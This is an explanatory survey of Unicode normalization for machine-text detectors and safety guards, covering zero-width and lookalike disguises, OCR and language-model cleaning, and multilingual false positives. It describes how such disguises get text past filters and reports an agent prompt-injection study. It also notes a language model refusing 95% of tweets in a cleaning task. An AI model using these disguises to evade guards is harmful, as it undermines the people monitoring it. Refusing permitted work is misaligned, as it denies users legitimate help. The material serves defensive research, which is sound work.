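Earlier tests had usually disguised the machine-written texts and compared them with clean human ones. But human writing can also contain odd characters, for example after being copied from a web page or run through a grammar tool. Shill and Nandi therefore applied every change to both groups, which they call two-sided evaluation. For each detector, they used half of the clean human documents to set a threshold that flagged 1% of them, and the other half to check it.

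One of the detectors measures how predictable a text is to a small language model and treats predictable text as machine-written. The table shows its results on RAID when the researchers inserted zero-width characters and then removed them.

| Text that the detector scored | Machine documents flagged | Human documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21% | 1% |
| With zero-width characters | 95% | 98.5% |
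| After sanitization | 21% | 1% |

The detector was flagging nearly everything, likely because the same invisible character, repeated throughout a document, is very easy to predict. A one-sided test would miss this, because comparing the 95% with the 1% for clean human documents would make the disguise appear to have greatly improved the detector.

Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine text above a random human one. A one-sided test applies the change only to the machine texts, while a two-sided test applies it to both the human and machine texts. This detector's AUROC was 0.752 on clean text, 0.996 in the one-sided test and 0.576 in the two-sided test, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Shill and Nandi tried 162 combinations of detector and change. The one-sided test showed an improvement in 39 of them, but none of these was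 still a significant improvement in the two-sided test.

The same mistake is easy to make with a guard. Suppose the bank tests its guard on a thousand disguised attacks and a thousand plain English customer messages. A guard that flagged every non-ASCII character would get a perfect score, then block most of the bank's Russian customers. The harmless half of the test needs the same odd characters as the attacks, as well as ordinary text in every language the customers use.

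Shill and Nandi's sanitizer strips zero-width characters, replaces lookalikes using a table of 47 pairs, and then applies NFKC. It restored 97% of the zero-width documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters in the originals. On documents with lookalike letters, sanitization brought the detectors back to between 86% and 104% of their detection rate on clean text. Binoculars, one of the stronger detectors, caught 74% of clean machine-written documents, 16% of those with lookalikes, and about 72% after sanitization.

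Normalization restored only 31% of the lookalike documents exactly, because the table lacked one of the two characters that RAID's program substitutes for a capital I. The detectors could still work with a few of these characters left in the text, but a rule that searches for an exact phrase would miss the phrase if it contained one.

### A short table or the full one

Shill and Nandi also replaced the 47 pairs with the 1,861 entries in Unicode's confusables table that map to ASCII characters. They counted how many substituted letters each table reversed and how many of the 2,160 clean documents in each collection it altered. The last column gives the number of altered documents per 10,000 clean ones.

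| Collection | Table | Substituted letters reversed | Clean documents altered, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 pairs | 99.3% | about 280 |
| RAID | Unicode, 1,861 entries | 99.9% | about 1,530 |
| DetectRL | 47 pairs | 61.8% | about 80 |
| DetectRL | Unicode, 1,861 entries | 98.0% | about 200 |

On RAID, the full table altered about 1,250 more clean documents per 10,000 than the short table did, and the share of substitutions it reversed was only 0.6 percentage points higher. On DetectRL, it altered about 125 more per 10,000, and the share it reversed was 36 points higher. The case for the short table therefore rests mostly on RAID, but the researchers chose the table's 47 pairs to cover the characters that RAID's program substitutes. DetectRL is a better test of how well a short table reverses substitutions it wasn't designed to cover.

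Altering a document does not necessarily cause a detector to misjudge it. With the full table, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more clean human documents than before, while none did with the short table. One of those four also flagged more clean documents when the researchers added a step to the short table that collapses repeated spaces, so the larger table may not be the only cause. The full table's recovery of lookalike text was slightly worse than the short table's for four detectors, slightly better for three and the same for two.

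Normalization would do more harm if the software sent the altered text to the language model instead of keeping it as a comparison copy, because all 1,530 documents would then reach the model with wrong characters.

Shill and Nandi recommend a table matched to the expected attacks. That works for a benchmark, but a public service doesn't know which characters people will try next. A safer approach is to start with a short table, log any lookalikes it misses, and test each new entry on ordinary messages before adding it.

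### Normalizing the training data

Even if normalization helps a classifier read disguised text, *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that normalizing the training data removes useful examples. RAID contains 13,371 human articles, each in a clean version and several altered ones. Normalization turns the lookalike, zero-width and extra-space versions back into the clean one, and the usual deduplication then deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 rows, only 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%.

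The study trained versions of a detector on raw and on normalized text, and tested each version on both. The table gives the share of machine-written documents each combination caught when it flagged 1% of human-written ones.

| Training text | Test text | Machine documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |

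The last three rows are too close to rank. Each figure comes from one training run, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds varied by more than 10 points. The low figure in the first row is more convincing because it comes almost entirely from two kinds of disguise. A detector trained on normalized text caught 11.05% of raw documents with lookalikes and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on raw text raised these to 85.78% and 73.80%. Normalizing the test text as well raised both to 96.98%, the same as for undisguised documents.

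Normalization had almost no effect on two other collections without Unicode disguises. However, the study used only English, and its pipeline strips every accent, which would do more harm in most other languages.

A team that trains its own guard should therefore keep the disguised examples in the training data and normalize messages when the guard runs. A team that buys a guard can put a normalizer in front of it without retraining. A guard trained on clean text should not receive raw messages.

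### Mapping by shape or by sound

The choice of mapping matters as much as where it runs. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, NFKC had no effect on the attack, and only mapping the lookalike letters back to Latin helped.

Programmers often convert text to ASCII with libraries such as Unidecode, which map letters by sound. These libraries turn the Cyrillic р into r, because Russians pronounce it that way. Somebody who puts that letter into "paypal" chose it because it looks like a p, so a filter should convert it to p.

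*Adversarial-Text Defense*, by the developer of the translit library, reports a benchmark of eight tools on six kinds of disguise. Libraries that map characters by sound recovered about half of the texts with lookalikes, while translit, which maps them by shape, recovered all of them. Unidecode also made some texts worse by turning invisible characters into visible ones. Converting everything to lowercase lowered the performance of classifiers that distinguish capitals by 3.4 percentage points.

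The perfect score warrants some caution because the developer tested his own tool, and the 17 Cyrillic and 19 Greek lookalikes in the test came from the same Unicode table as the library's mapping. The documentation acknowledges this limit and adds that about 89% of the lookalike letters that Deng, Linsky and Wright found are missing from that table.

The measure also doesn't penalize damage that a tool does to both the disguised and plain versions of a text. If C disguises a text t and P is the normalizer, the benchmark counts a success whenever P(C(t)) = P(t). Because it compares the result with the normalized clean text, not the original, a function that deleted every message would score 100%. The measure shows whether the two versions end up the same, which is what a comparison copy needs. A test also needs a separate count of damaged clean texts, like Shill and Nandi's, to show whether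 the result is still readable.

### Normalization by a language model

No table can list every lookalike, but a language model can often guess the intended letter from the rest of the word. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) tested two ways of doing this on tweets. In the direct method, a model received a few examples and replaced any characters it judged to be lookalikes. In the indirect method, a program replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model filled in the blanks.

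The direct method worked better. The researchers tested it on 700 real tweets containing lookalikes, using four hate-speech classifiers that had not been trained on those tweets. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of offensive tweets the classifier caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

| Classifier | No normalization | Unidecode | GPT-4o-mini, direct | Corrected by a person |
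|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

GPT-4o-mini came within 0.02 of the human corrections for every classifier. The study compared it only with tools that map by sound and with NFC and NFKD, which don't map lookalikes. It did not test a table of confusables, which might have done nearly as well at a fraction of the cost because most of the lookalikes in the tweets were Cyrillic.

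The language models also made mistakes that a table would not. Both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes censored a swear word with asterisks when they should only have corrected one letter, which could hide the word from a filter. Llama often refused to process tweets, typically when the examples in its instructions contained offensive language. With one set of examples, it refused 95.1% of the tweets. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, which would probably make fewer such errors.

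The indirect method has a more basic problem. It leaves no letters from which to recover a word when every letter is a lookalike, and it would turn a genuine Russian sentence into underscores.

A language model that cleans text also has to read it, so instructions hidden in a message could influence the cleaning. The model's output may also vary between runs, which makes a missed phrase harder to investigate. Both are reasons to use its version as an extra copy for comparison, separate from the working text.

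### Reading an image of the text

Optical character recognition (OCR) is another way to avoid tables. Boucher and colleagues drew each message as an image, ran OCR on it, and gave the recognized text to the model. Invisible characters disappear because they leave nothing in the image, and reordered text comes out in the order a reader sees.

One test ran the input to an English–French translation model through OCR, using 500 sentences for each kind of disguise. This stopped every attack that relied on invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used lookalikes. It also lowered the quality of ordinary translations by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread clean text.

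The same group later found that adding combining marks to text changes its image enough to confuse OCR, though people can usually ignore a stray accent (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023, *When Vision Fails*). With OCR in front of it, IBM's toxic-comment filter classified 87.6% of comments correctly. Two added marks pushed this below 50%, and five reduced it to 31.8%. In a survey of 194 people, between 80.4% and 99.5% judged each of 12 sample sentences correctly, including six that the filter got wrong.

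The researchers recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text as an image. The program should apply NFD first, to split accented letters into letters and marks. Deleting the marks also removes genuine accents, so they suggest retraining the OCR model where accents matter.

Image-based checks are also harder to use on long text. A model usually accepts images of one fixed size, so the program has to cut the text into pieces, and a word split between two images is harder to read. For a service that handles long documents, it makes more sense to run these checks on a few suspicious passages than on every message.

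### Safety guards with and without normalization

Developers often include normalization in a guard without measuring its effect separately, as in the CASCADE audit. *Baszta* (2026) measures it for a classifier that assigns Polish text to categories of harm. Before classification, a program maps Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes to Latin letters, rejoins words split with spaces, shortens runs of repeated letters, and turns digits and symbols used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone.

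The researchers disguised 520 Polish prompts in several ways. The table gives the classifier's average F1 score over the harm categories and the share of its decisions that differed from those it made on the clean prompts. The average F1 score on the clean prompts was 0.496.

| Disguise | F1 without normalization | F1 with it | Decisions changed without it | Decisions changed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
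| Lookalike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits and symbols as letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |

Normalization completely reversed the effect of the lookalikes, which had done the least damage. Spaces and symbols hurt the classifier four to five times as much, but most discussions of Unicode security leave them out because they are ordinary ASCII. A guard for English or Polish may gain more from rejoining split words than from a longer table of lookalikes.

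The clean score of 0.496 is also a practical ceiling, because a normalizer can at best restore the undisguised text, and this guard made many mistakes on that text too.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents that make payments, lists what its input scanner catches without a separate decoding step. The scanner detects directives disguised with lookalike characters, zero-width characters, fullwidth letters or HTML numeric codes. It misses text in Base64, which represents data with 64 plain characters, and text in the percent codes used in web addresses. It catches only some of the instructions that are split across several fields. The list doesn't include detection rates.

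### Changes that no character mapping undoes

Shill and Nandi measured the overlap in three-character sequences between each altered document and its original, before and after sanitization. A score of 1 means the sequences were the same.

| Change | Similarity before sanitization | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| Lookalike letters | 0.118 | 0.988 |
| Synonyms | 0.689 | 0.688 |
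| Paraphrase | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Misspellings | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Normalization can't undo a synonym swap, because synonyms are spelled with ordinary letters. In the test, replacing about a fifth of the words in a typical document with synonyms cut the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. Similarly, the bank's rule for the phrase "wire transfer" misses a customer who asks to "send money to my sister's account abroad", even after normalization.

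Misspellings are hard to normalize because correcting them requires guessing the intended word. The normalizer that Bitton and colleagues tested leaves "texht" unchanged and doesn't separate two words run together. Missing accents cause a similar problem. In Polish, "sąd" means "court" and "sad" means "orchard", so a table can't be used to tell whether "sad" is missing an accent. The canonicalizer in *Baszta* deliberately leaves such words unchanged.

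Context helps with some of these cases. translit cites BitAbuse, a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues of real phishing messages. Lookup tables restored about 35% of the altered words in those messages, and a model that used the surrounding text restored about 96%. The 35% is far below the near-perfect benchmark scores, probably because real phishers don't limit themselves to the characters in a published table.

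Encodings such as Base64 can be reversed by decoding, but not by mapping characters one at a time. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* proposes decoding repeatedly until nothing changes, and scanning the text again at every level. The software should decode comparison copies, because passing decoded text to the model could turn a harmless string in a customer's file into an instruction that the model would not otherwise have read.

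Paraphrasing the whole message is a broader alternative, but it preserves the meaning, including any harmful instruction. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents that met malicious instructions in files and program output. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them, 58.2% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Paraphrasing the input lowered the success rate by 16.3 percentage points on average, but raised it for two of the five models. Explicitly telling the agents not to follow such instructions lowered the rate to 14.3%.

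The same test included two guards designed for chat, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, and about 44% of attacks still succeeded with either one. The guards were reading plain-text instructions inside files and program output, a setting they were not designed for. Disguised characters were not the main difficulty, and a normalizer would have left the text mostly unchanged.

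## What normalization costs people who write in other scripts

A normalizer built to catch disguised English can damage legitimate text in other languages. This damage is easiest to measure for domain names, because researchers can check which names a registry refuses.

### Accented names that owners cannot have

Many companies have an accent in their name but not in their web address. Nestlé, for example, uses nestle.com. In *Funny Accents*, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and Joosen (2019) looked for the addresses such companies might prefer. They visited a million popular sites, compared the words in each page's title with the address, and added the title's accents to the address wherever the two matched. This produced 15,276 names, such as nestlé.com and uni-köln.de.

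| Status of the accented name | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to any buyer through an ordinary registrar | 6,608 | 43% |
| Blocked as too similar to another name, or open only to certain buyers | 4,116 | 27% |
| Refused under the registry's character rules | 1,363 | 9% |
| Already registered | 3,189 | 21% |

The character rules prevented anyone, including the companies themselves, from registering 9% of the names. Few registries accept the letter Š, so the Czech carmaker Škoda cannot register many of its natural addresses. Another 43% were open to anyone, including impostors, and customers have good reason to trust a correctly spelled name. About half of the registered names belonged to the owner of the plain address, and 35% belonged to others, mostly speculators. The researchers found no malicious activity on them. The data are from 2018 and cover only Latin letters, so they don't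 show how owners of Cyrillic or Arabic names fare.

Chrome can also harm legitimate owners of accented domain names, because it strips accents before comparing a name with popular sites. Le Pochat and colleagues found that this rule made Chrome display 125 of the names they studied in Punycode, including 21 that belonged to the owner of the popular site. If one of these owners switched to the accented address, Chrome users would see an unreadable string of characters instead.

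Mozilla wants "a level playing field for non-Latin scripts" and leaves it to the registries to deal with lookalikes. The best argument for this policy is that Chrome's stricter rules burden non-Latin names but not their Latin lookalikes. Chrome's whole-script rule puts сахар.com ("sugar") in Punycode but shows the Latin caxap.com normally, although either could be mistaken for the other.

Chrome's rules for displaying domain names seem justified. Many registrars sell confusable names, so someone else has to protect users. According to Chromium's policy document, showing Punycode or warnings too widely would make the web less usable around the world, but in the 2017 test the rules affected few international names under .com. The owner of an affected name loses only a readable address, while someone who trusts a false apple.com may lose a password. A filter that rewrites or blocks messages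 would do more harm to legitimate users, and in many languages it would do so often.

### What folding does to ordinary words

| Original word | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ресторан, Russian for "restaurant" | Cyrillic lookalikes become Latin | pecтopaн, a mixture of two alphabets |
| νερό, Greek for "water" | Greek lookalikes become Latin | vεpó, a mixture of two alphabets |
| мой, Russian for "my" | Delete combining marks | мои, "my" before a plural noun |
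| má, Vietnamese for "mother" | Delete combining marks | ma, "ghost" |
| फूल, Hindi for "flower" | Delete combining marks | फल, "fruit" |

The full confusables table altered about 15% of even the clean English documents in one collection, and any table that includes the Cyrillic а, е and о would alter nearly every Russian sentence.

The last three results are worse than the first two because they are real words, so a spelling checker would accept them. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) describes the usual way of removing accents, which is to convert the text to NFD and then delete every character in Unicode's category of nonspacing marks. That category contains the French acute accent, but also the curve over the Russian й and several Hindi vowel signs. Other Hindi vowel signs survive because Unicode classifies them as spacing marks. Deleting every kind of mark would turn both दिन ("day")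 and दान ("donation") into the same two consonants. Deleting joiners does similar damage to Persian and Sinhala.

Vietnamese loses the most information of any language written in Latin letters when normalization removes diacritics. *On the Use of Machine Translation-Based Approaches for Vietnamese Diacritic Restoration* (2017) cites figures that 95% of Vietnamese words carry diacritics and that 80% of those words become ambiguous without them. In a form or database, this can make place names ambiguous. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, reports that 17.5% of the old wards share a name with a differently spelled ward once diacritics are removed.

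Software also makes more mistakes when it reads text without its diacritics. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) tested several models on altered Vietnamese text, and removing the diacritics did the most harm. In three of the models, between 12% and 28% of all predictions changed from right to wrong.

Vietnamese people often leave out diacritics because typing them is slower and requires a special keyboard program. A filter that matches only correctly spelled text would miss those messages. It can also search a copy of the text with the diacritics removed, as long as it treats a match there as weaker evidence than a match in the original.

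Unicode normalization can also do too little. Some Vietnamese syllables can be written with the tone mark in either of two places, as in hòa and hoà. NFC leaves these as different strings, so the software behind *ViAdminShift* has its own rule to unify them.

### Why honest text mixes scripts

A Serbian might ask a friend "Пошаљи ми PDF преко WhatsApp-а" ("Send me the PDF on WhatsApp"). The sentence is in Cyrillic except for "PDF" and "WhatsApp", which are in Latin script, and the а after the hyphen is a Cyrillic case ending. Unicode's word-boundary rules split "WhatsApp-а" at the hyphen, so a check for mixed scripts within single words would accept it, but a program that splits only at spaces would report a mixed-script word.

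Similar mixtures occur in most languages. An engineer writes λ for a wavelength in an English report. A Hindi speaker may switch to English halfway through a sentence, or write Hindi in Latin letters throughout. Serbian and Uzbek both use two alphabets, so one document may quote another in a different script.

Lookalike characters are widespread on social media, where people and brands make stylistic use of them as part of how they present themselves (Di Cristofaro, 2025, *Data interference*). Di Cristofaro tested three programs that linguists use to count words on a sentence with styled letters and an emoji. A person would count eight items, but the programs counted nine or thirteen. He recommends processing such characters before analysis while keeping the collection faithful to what the author wrote and readers saw.

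### Lookalikes that appear by accident

Uzbekistan is moving from Cyrillic to Latin letters, and official documents often contain both. Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, studied engineering reports that had been scanned and converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR). When a letter looks the same in both alphabets, the OCR program has to guess which alphabet it belongs to.

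The researchers found that the program had made errors in 359 places in 5,204 lines of text. Just over half involved a single letter. In 32 cases an entire word had moved to the other alphabet, so a mixed-script check would find nothing. Such errors were almost five times as dense on pages that mixed alphabets. The text contained the same substitutions as a homograph attack, although nobody had tried to deceive anyone.

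Correcting a misread word sometimes means changing Latin letters to Cyrillic. The program read the Uzbek word ер ("ground") as the Latin letters "ep", and the network term "PoE" as Cyrillic. A table that turns every lookalike into Latin would correct "PoE" but leave "ep" wrong.

| System | Wrong letters or words restored | New errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7.2% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model | 52.4% | 1,132 |
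| A small model trained on realistic errors | 91.3% | 84 |

The rule-based corrector had fixed 99.3% of the errors in artificial test data, which is a good reason to distrust perfect scores on generated disguises. Qwen often changed strings that were already right, such as the building-code number KMK 2.01.03-19. The specialised model's software guards against this by keeping the original line if the correction would change more than three characters.

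All the documents came from one organisation, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but any bank that accepts scanned contracts in Uzbek should expect lookalike letters every day. Ochilov and colleagues point out that Unicode's standard treats mixed-script strings as a warning sign, though they are ordinary in Uzbek.

### How guards' errors differ by language

A guard can learn a bias against other scripts from its training data. In an early design of *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating harmless examples too reduced the problem, but the smaller released version still wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1%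 in English.

The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in those languages. Their figures don't support this well. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the training data for Indian languages but 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard flagged 22.5% of harmless prompts.

Filters can also make the opposite error and miss harmful text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a successor that screens models' answers instead of users' prompts, missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught only 58% of harmful prompts in one multilingual test and 29% in another, although at least 95% of its flags were correct in both.

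Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both kinds of error on the same systems. They used public test sentences that native speakers had written or checked in eleven languages. The harmful sentences expressed hatred without slurs or swear words. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. The table shows results in four of the languages for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a guard from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ranking score is the AUROC for telling hateful sentences from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the comparable accuracy of individual native speakers.

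| Language | Harmless flagged | Hateful missed | Ranking score | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Hindi has the lowest false positive rate in the table because the guard handles the language so poorly that it flags little of anything. A larger version with 0.6 billion parameters did no better on this Hindi, again scoring 0.54, although the average across nine other languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

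The guards are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, and the test sentences were deliberately difficult, so error rates on everyday messages would be lower. One of the five systems was a list of offensive words with its Hindi entries in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and it matched nothing when the Hindi sentences were in Latin letters. Converting the sentences to Devanagari first, a form of canonicalization, might have helped, but the study didn't include that step.

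Small tests exaggerate gaps in error rates between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages. About 200 cases per language are enough to reliably detect a real shortfall of 10 points.

### Translating into English first

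Translation is canonicalization taken further. The function C maps many languages to one, so the guard needs to work only in English.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested toxicity detection on human-written comments in 17 languages. A translation system turned each comment into English, and a classifier then labeled it toxic or non-toxic.

| What translation competed against | Languages in which translation won |
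|---|---|
| Classifiers reading the original, without training on similar data | 13 of 16 |
| Classifiers reading the original, trained on similar data | 3 of 7 |
| A language model judging the original, in languages with little data online | 6 of 7 |

The first comparison takes the best combination of translator and classifier in each language, which favours translation because it has more combinations to choose from. Against one fixed multilingual classifier, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages. So translation is a strong default for a team without a classifier trained on its own kind of text. The study did not include recent multilingual guards such as HaloGuard, so the results here don't settle whether translation would beat them.

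Translation improved toxicity detection most in languages that already have plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it could widen the gap between well-served and badly served users. Language models also sometimes refused to translate toxic comments. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in every language, but improved toxicity detection mainly in the well-resourced ones.

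Translation can also fail without an obvious error. While building the training data for *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers found that a translation model had refused, in Swahili, to translate a request. Their refusal check looked for English phrases, so it accepted the refusal as a translation and the record kept a harmless label. In an audit described in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), only 202 of 296 requests kept their full meaning and intent after a model translated them from English into Igbo, a Nigerian language. Translation into English may be more accurate, but a guard that reads a softened version of a harmful request will probably let it through.

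Under the check-then-use rule, a verdict on the translation applies to the original only if the two mean the same thing, which software cannot prove. It is safer to add the translation to the copies the guard compares and have it read the original too.

### The same rule on two services

On the multilingual benchmark for *HaloGuard 2.0*, the guard missed about 7% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless ones. Only 16.6% of the answers were harmful, so false positives outnumbered misses by 1,482 to 360. Harmful messages are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false positives outnumber misses by an even larger ratio there.

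Suppose two banks, one with mostly English-speaking customers and one with mostly Serbian ones, each receive a million harmless messages and 1,000 disguised ones. Each bank tries a rule that flags any message containing two scripts, then a narrower rule that flags only messages with a single word that mixes scripts. Assume that:

- Both rules catch 900 of the 1,000 disguised messages at either bank.
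- Two scripts appear in 0.5% of harmless messages at the English bank and 20% at the Serbian one.
- A mixed-script word appears in 0.05% of harmless messages at the English bank and 1% at the Serbian one.

If the rule flags a share f of the H harmless messages and a share d of the D disguised ones, the harmless share of all flags is Hf / (Hf + Dd).

| Bank | Rule | Harmless messages flagged | Disguised messages flagged | Harmless share of flags |
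|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Two scripts in a message | 5,000 | 900 | 85% |
| Serbian | Two scripts in a message | 200,000 | 900 | 99.6% |
| English | Two scripts in a word | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| Serbian | Two scripts in a word | 10,000 | 900 | 92% |

The percentages for harmless messages are guesses, which each bank could replace with counts from a day's traffic. The difference between the banks comes entirely from how customers write, since the rule and the number of attacks are the same. Attacks may also be rarer. If only 100 messages were disguised and the rule caught 90, 85% of flags would be false even with the narrower rule at the English bank.

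A Hindi bank would resemble the Serbian one if its customers wrote in Devanagari with English terms in Latin letters. If they wrote Hindi entirely in Latin letters, the rule would almost never fire.

### Remedies and their limits

The reference procedure folds lookalikes only inside mixed-script words, so it leaves single-script words such as ресторан and νερό unchanged. But it folds every mixed word to Latin, even when the intended word is in another script. If an OCR program reads one letter of the Uzbek word ер as its Latin lookalike, folding makes the whole word Latin, and a rule that looks for the Uzbek spelling no longer matches. A guard with rules in Uzbek or Russian therefore also needs a copy of the input with mixed words folded to Cyrillic.

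Rules for each language can be more accurate, because the standard tools don't protect all languages equally. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much hidden data a person could store in text by swapping in lookalikes, and how much of that capacity each defence destroyed, across 40 language varieties. NFKC destroyed 39–45% of the capacity in languages written in Latin letters, but only 9–23% in the scripts of South and Southeast Asia. Unicode's Highly Restrictive script check destroyed about 35% in those Asian scripts, where most listed lookalikes come from related scripts, but at most 6% in Latin, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. A guard for Bengali that runs only NFKC therefore has little protection. These figures depend on Unicode's list of lookalikes, which is sparse for Indian scripts.

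Separate thresholds for each language can correct a classifier that scores one language higher than another. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, one toxicity classifier typically gave harmless French sentences a score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese ones 0.83, so a single cut-off of 0.5 would flag the typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French. But no threshold helps a guard that cannot score harmful sentences above harmless ones, as with Hindi in Latin letters. The software also has to identify the language, which is hard when a message is short, because people don't label their messages, although domain registries can ask applicants for a language tag.

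Flagging messages instead of blocking them shifts the burden from customers to reviewers. If a clerk spends one minute on each flag, reviewing the flags from the narrower rule in the example takes about 23 hours at the English bank and 182 at the Serbian one. A clerk who sees 11 harmless messages for every disguised one may also get bored and start approving everything.

*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a useful test for software that decides whether to allow a message, flag it or send it for review. The researchers rewrote 3,017 English posts as mixtures of Tamil and English with nearly the same meaning, then compared the decisions on each pair. A bank could run this test on its customers' messages, and any change in the decision would mostly reflect how the customer wrote.

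Appeals help people whose messages the bank blocked, if the bank tells them about the block and employs someone who reads their language. Counting successful appeals by language can also reveal a rule that treats one group badly. But appeals don't reveal missed harm, because nobody appeals against a message that got through. Missed harm was the problem in Arabic and Latin-letter Hindi in the hate-speech test, so a bank that relied on complaints would learn least about its guard's errors in the languages the guard reads worst.
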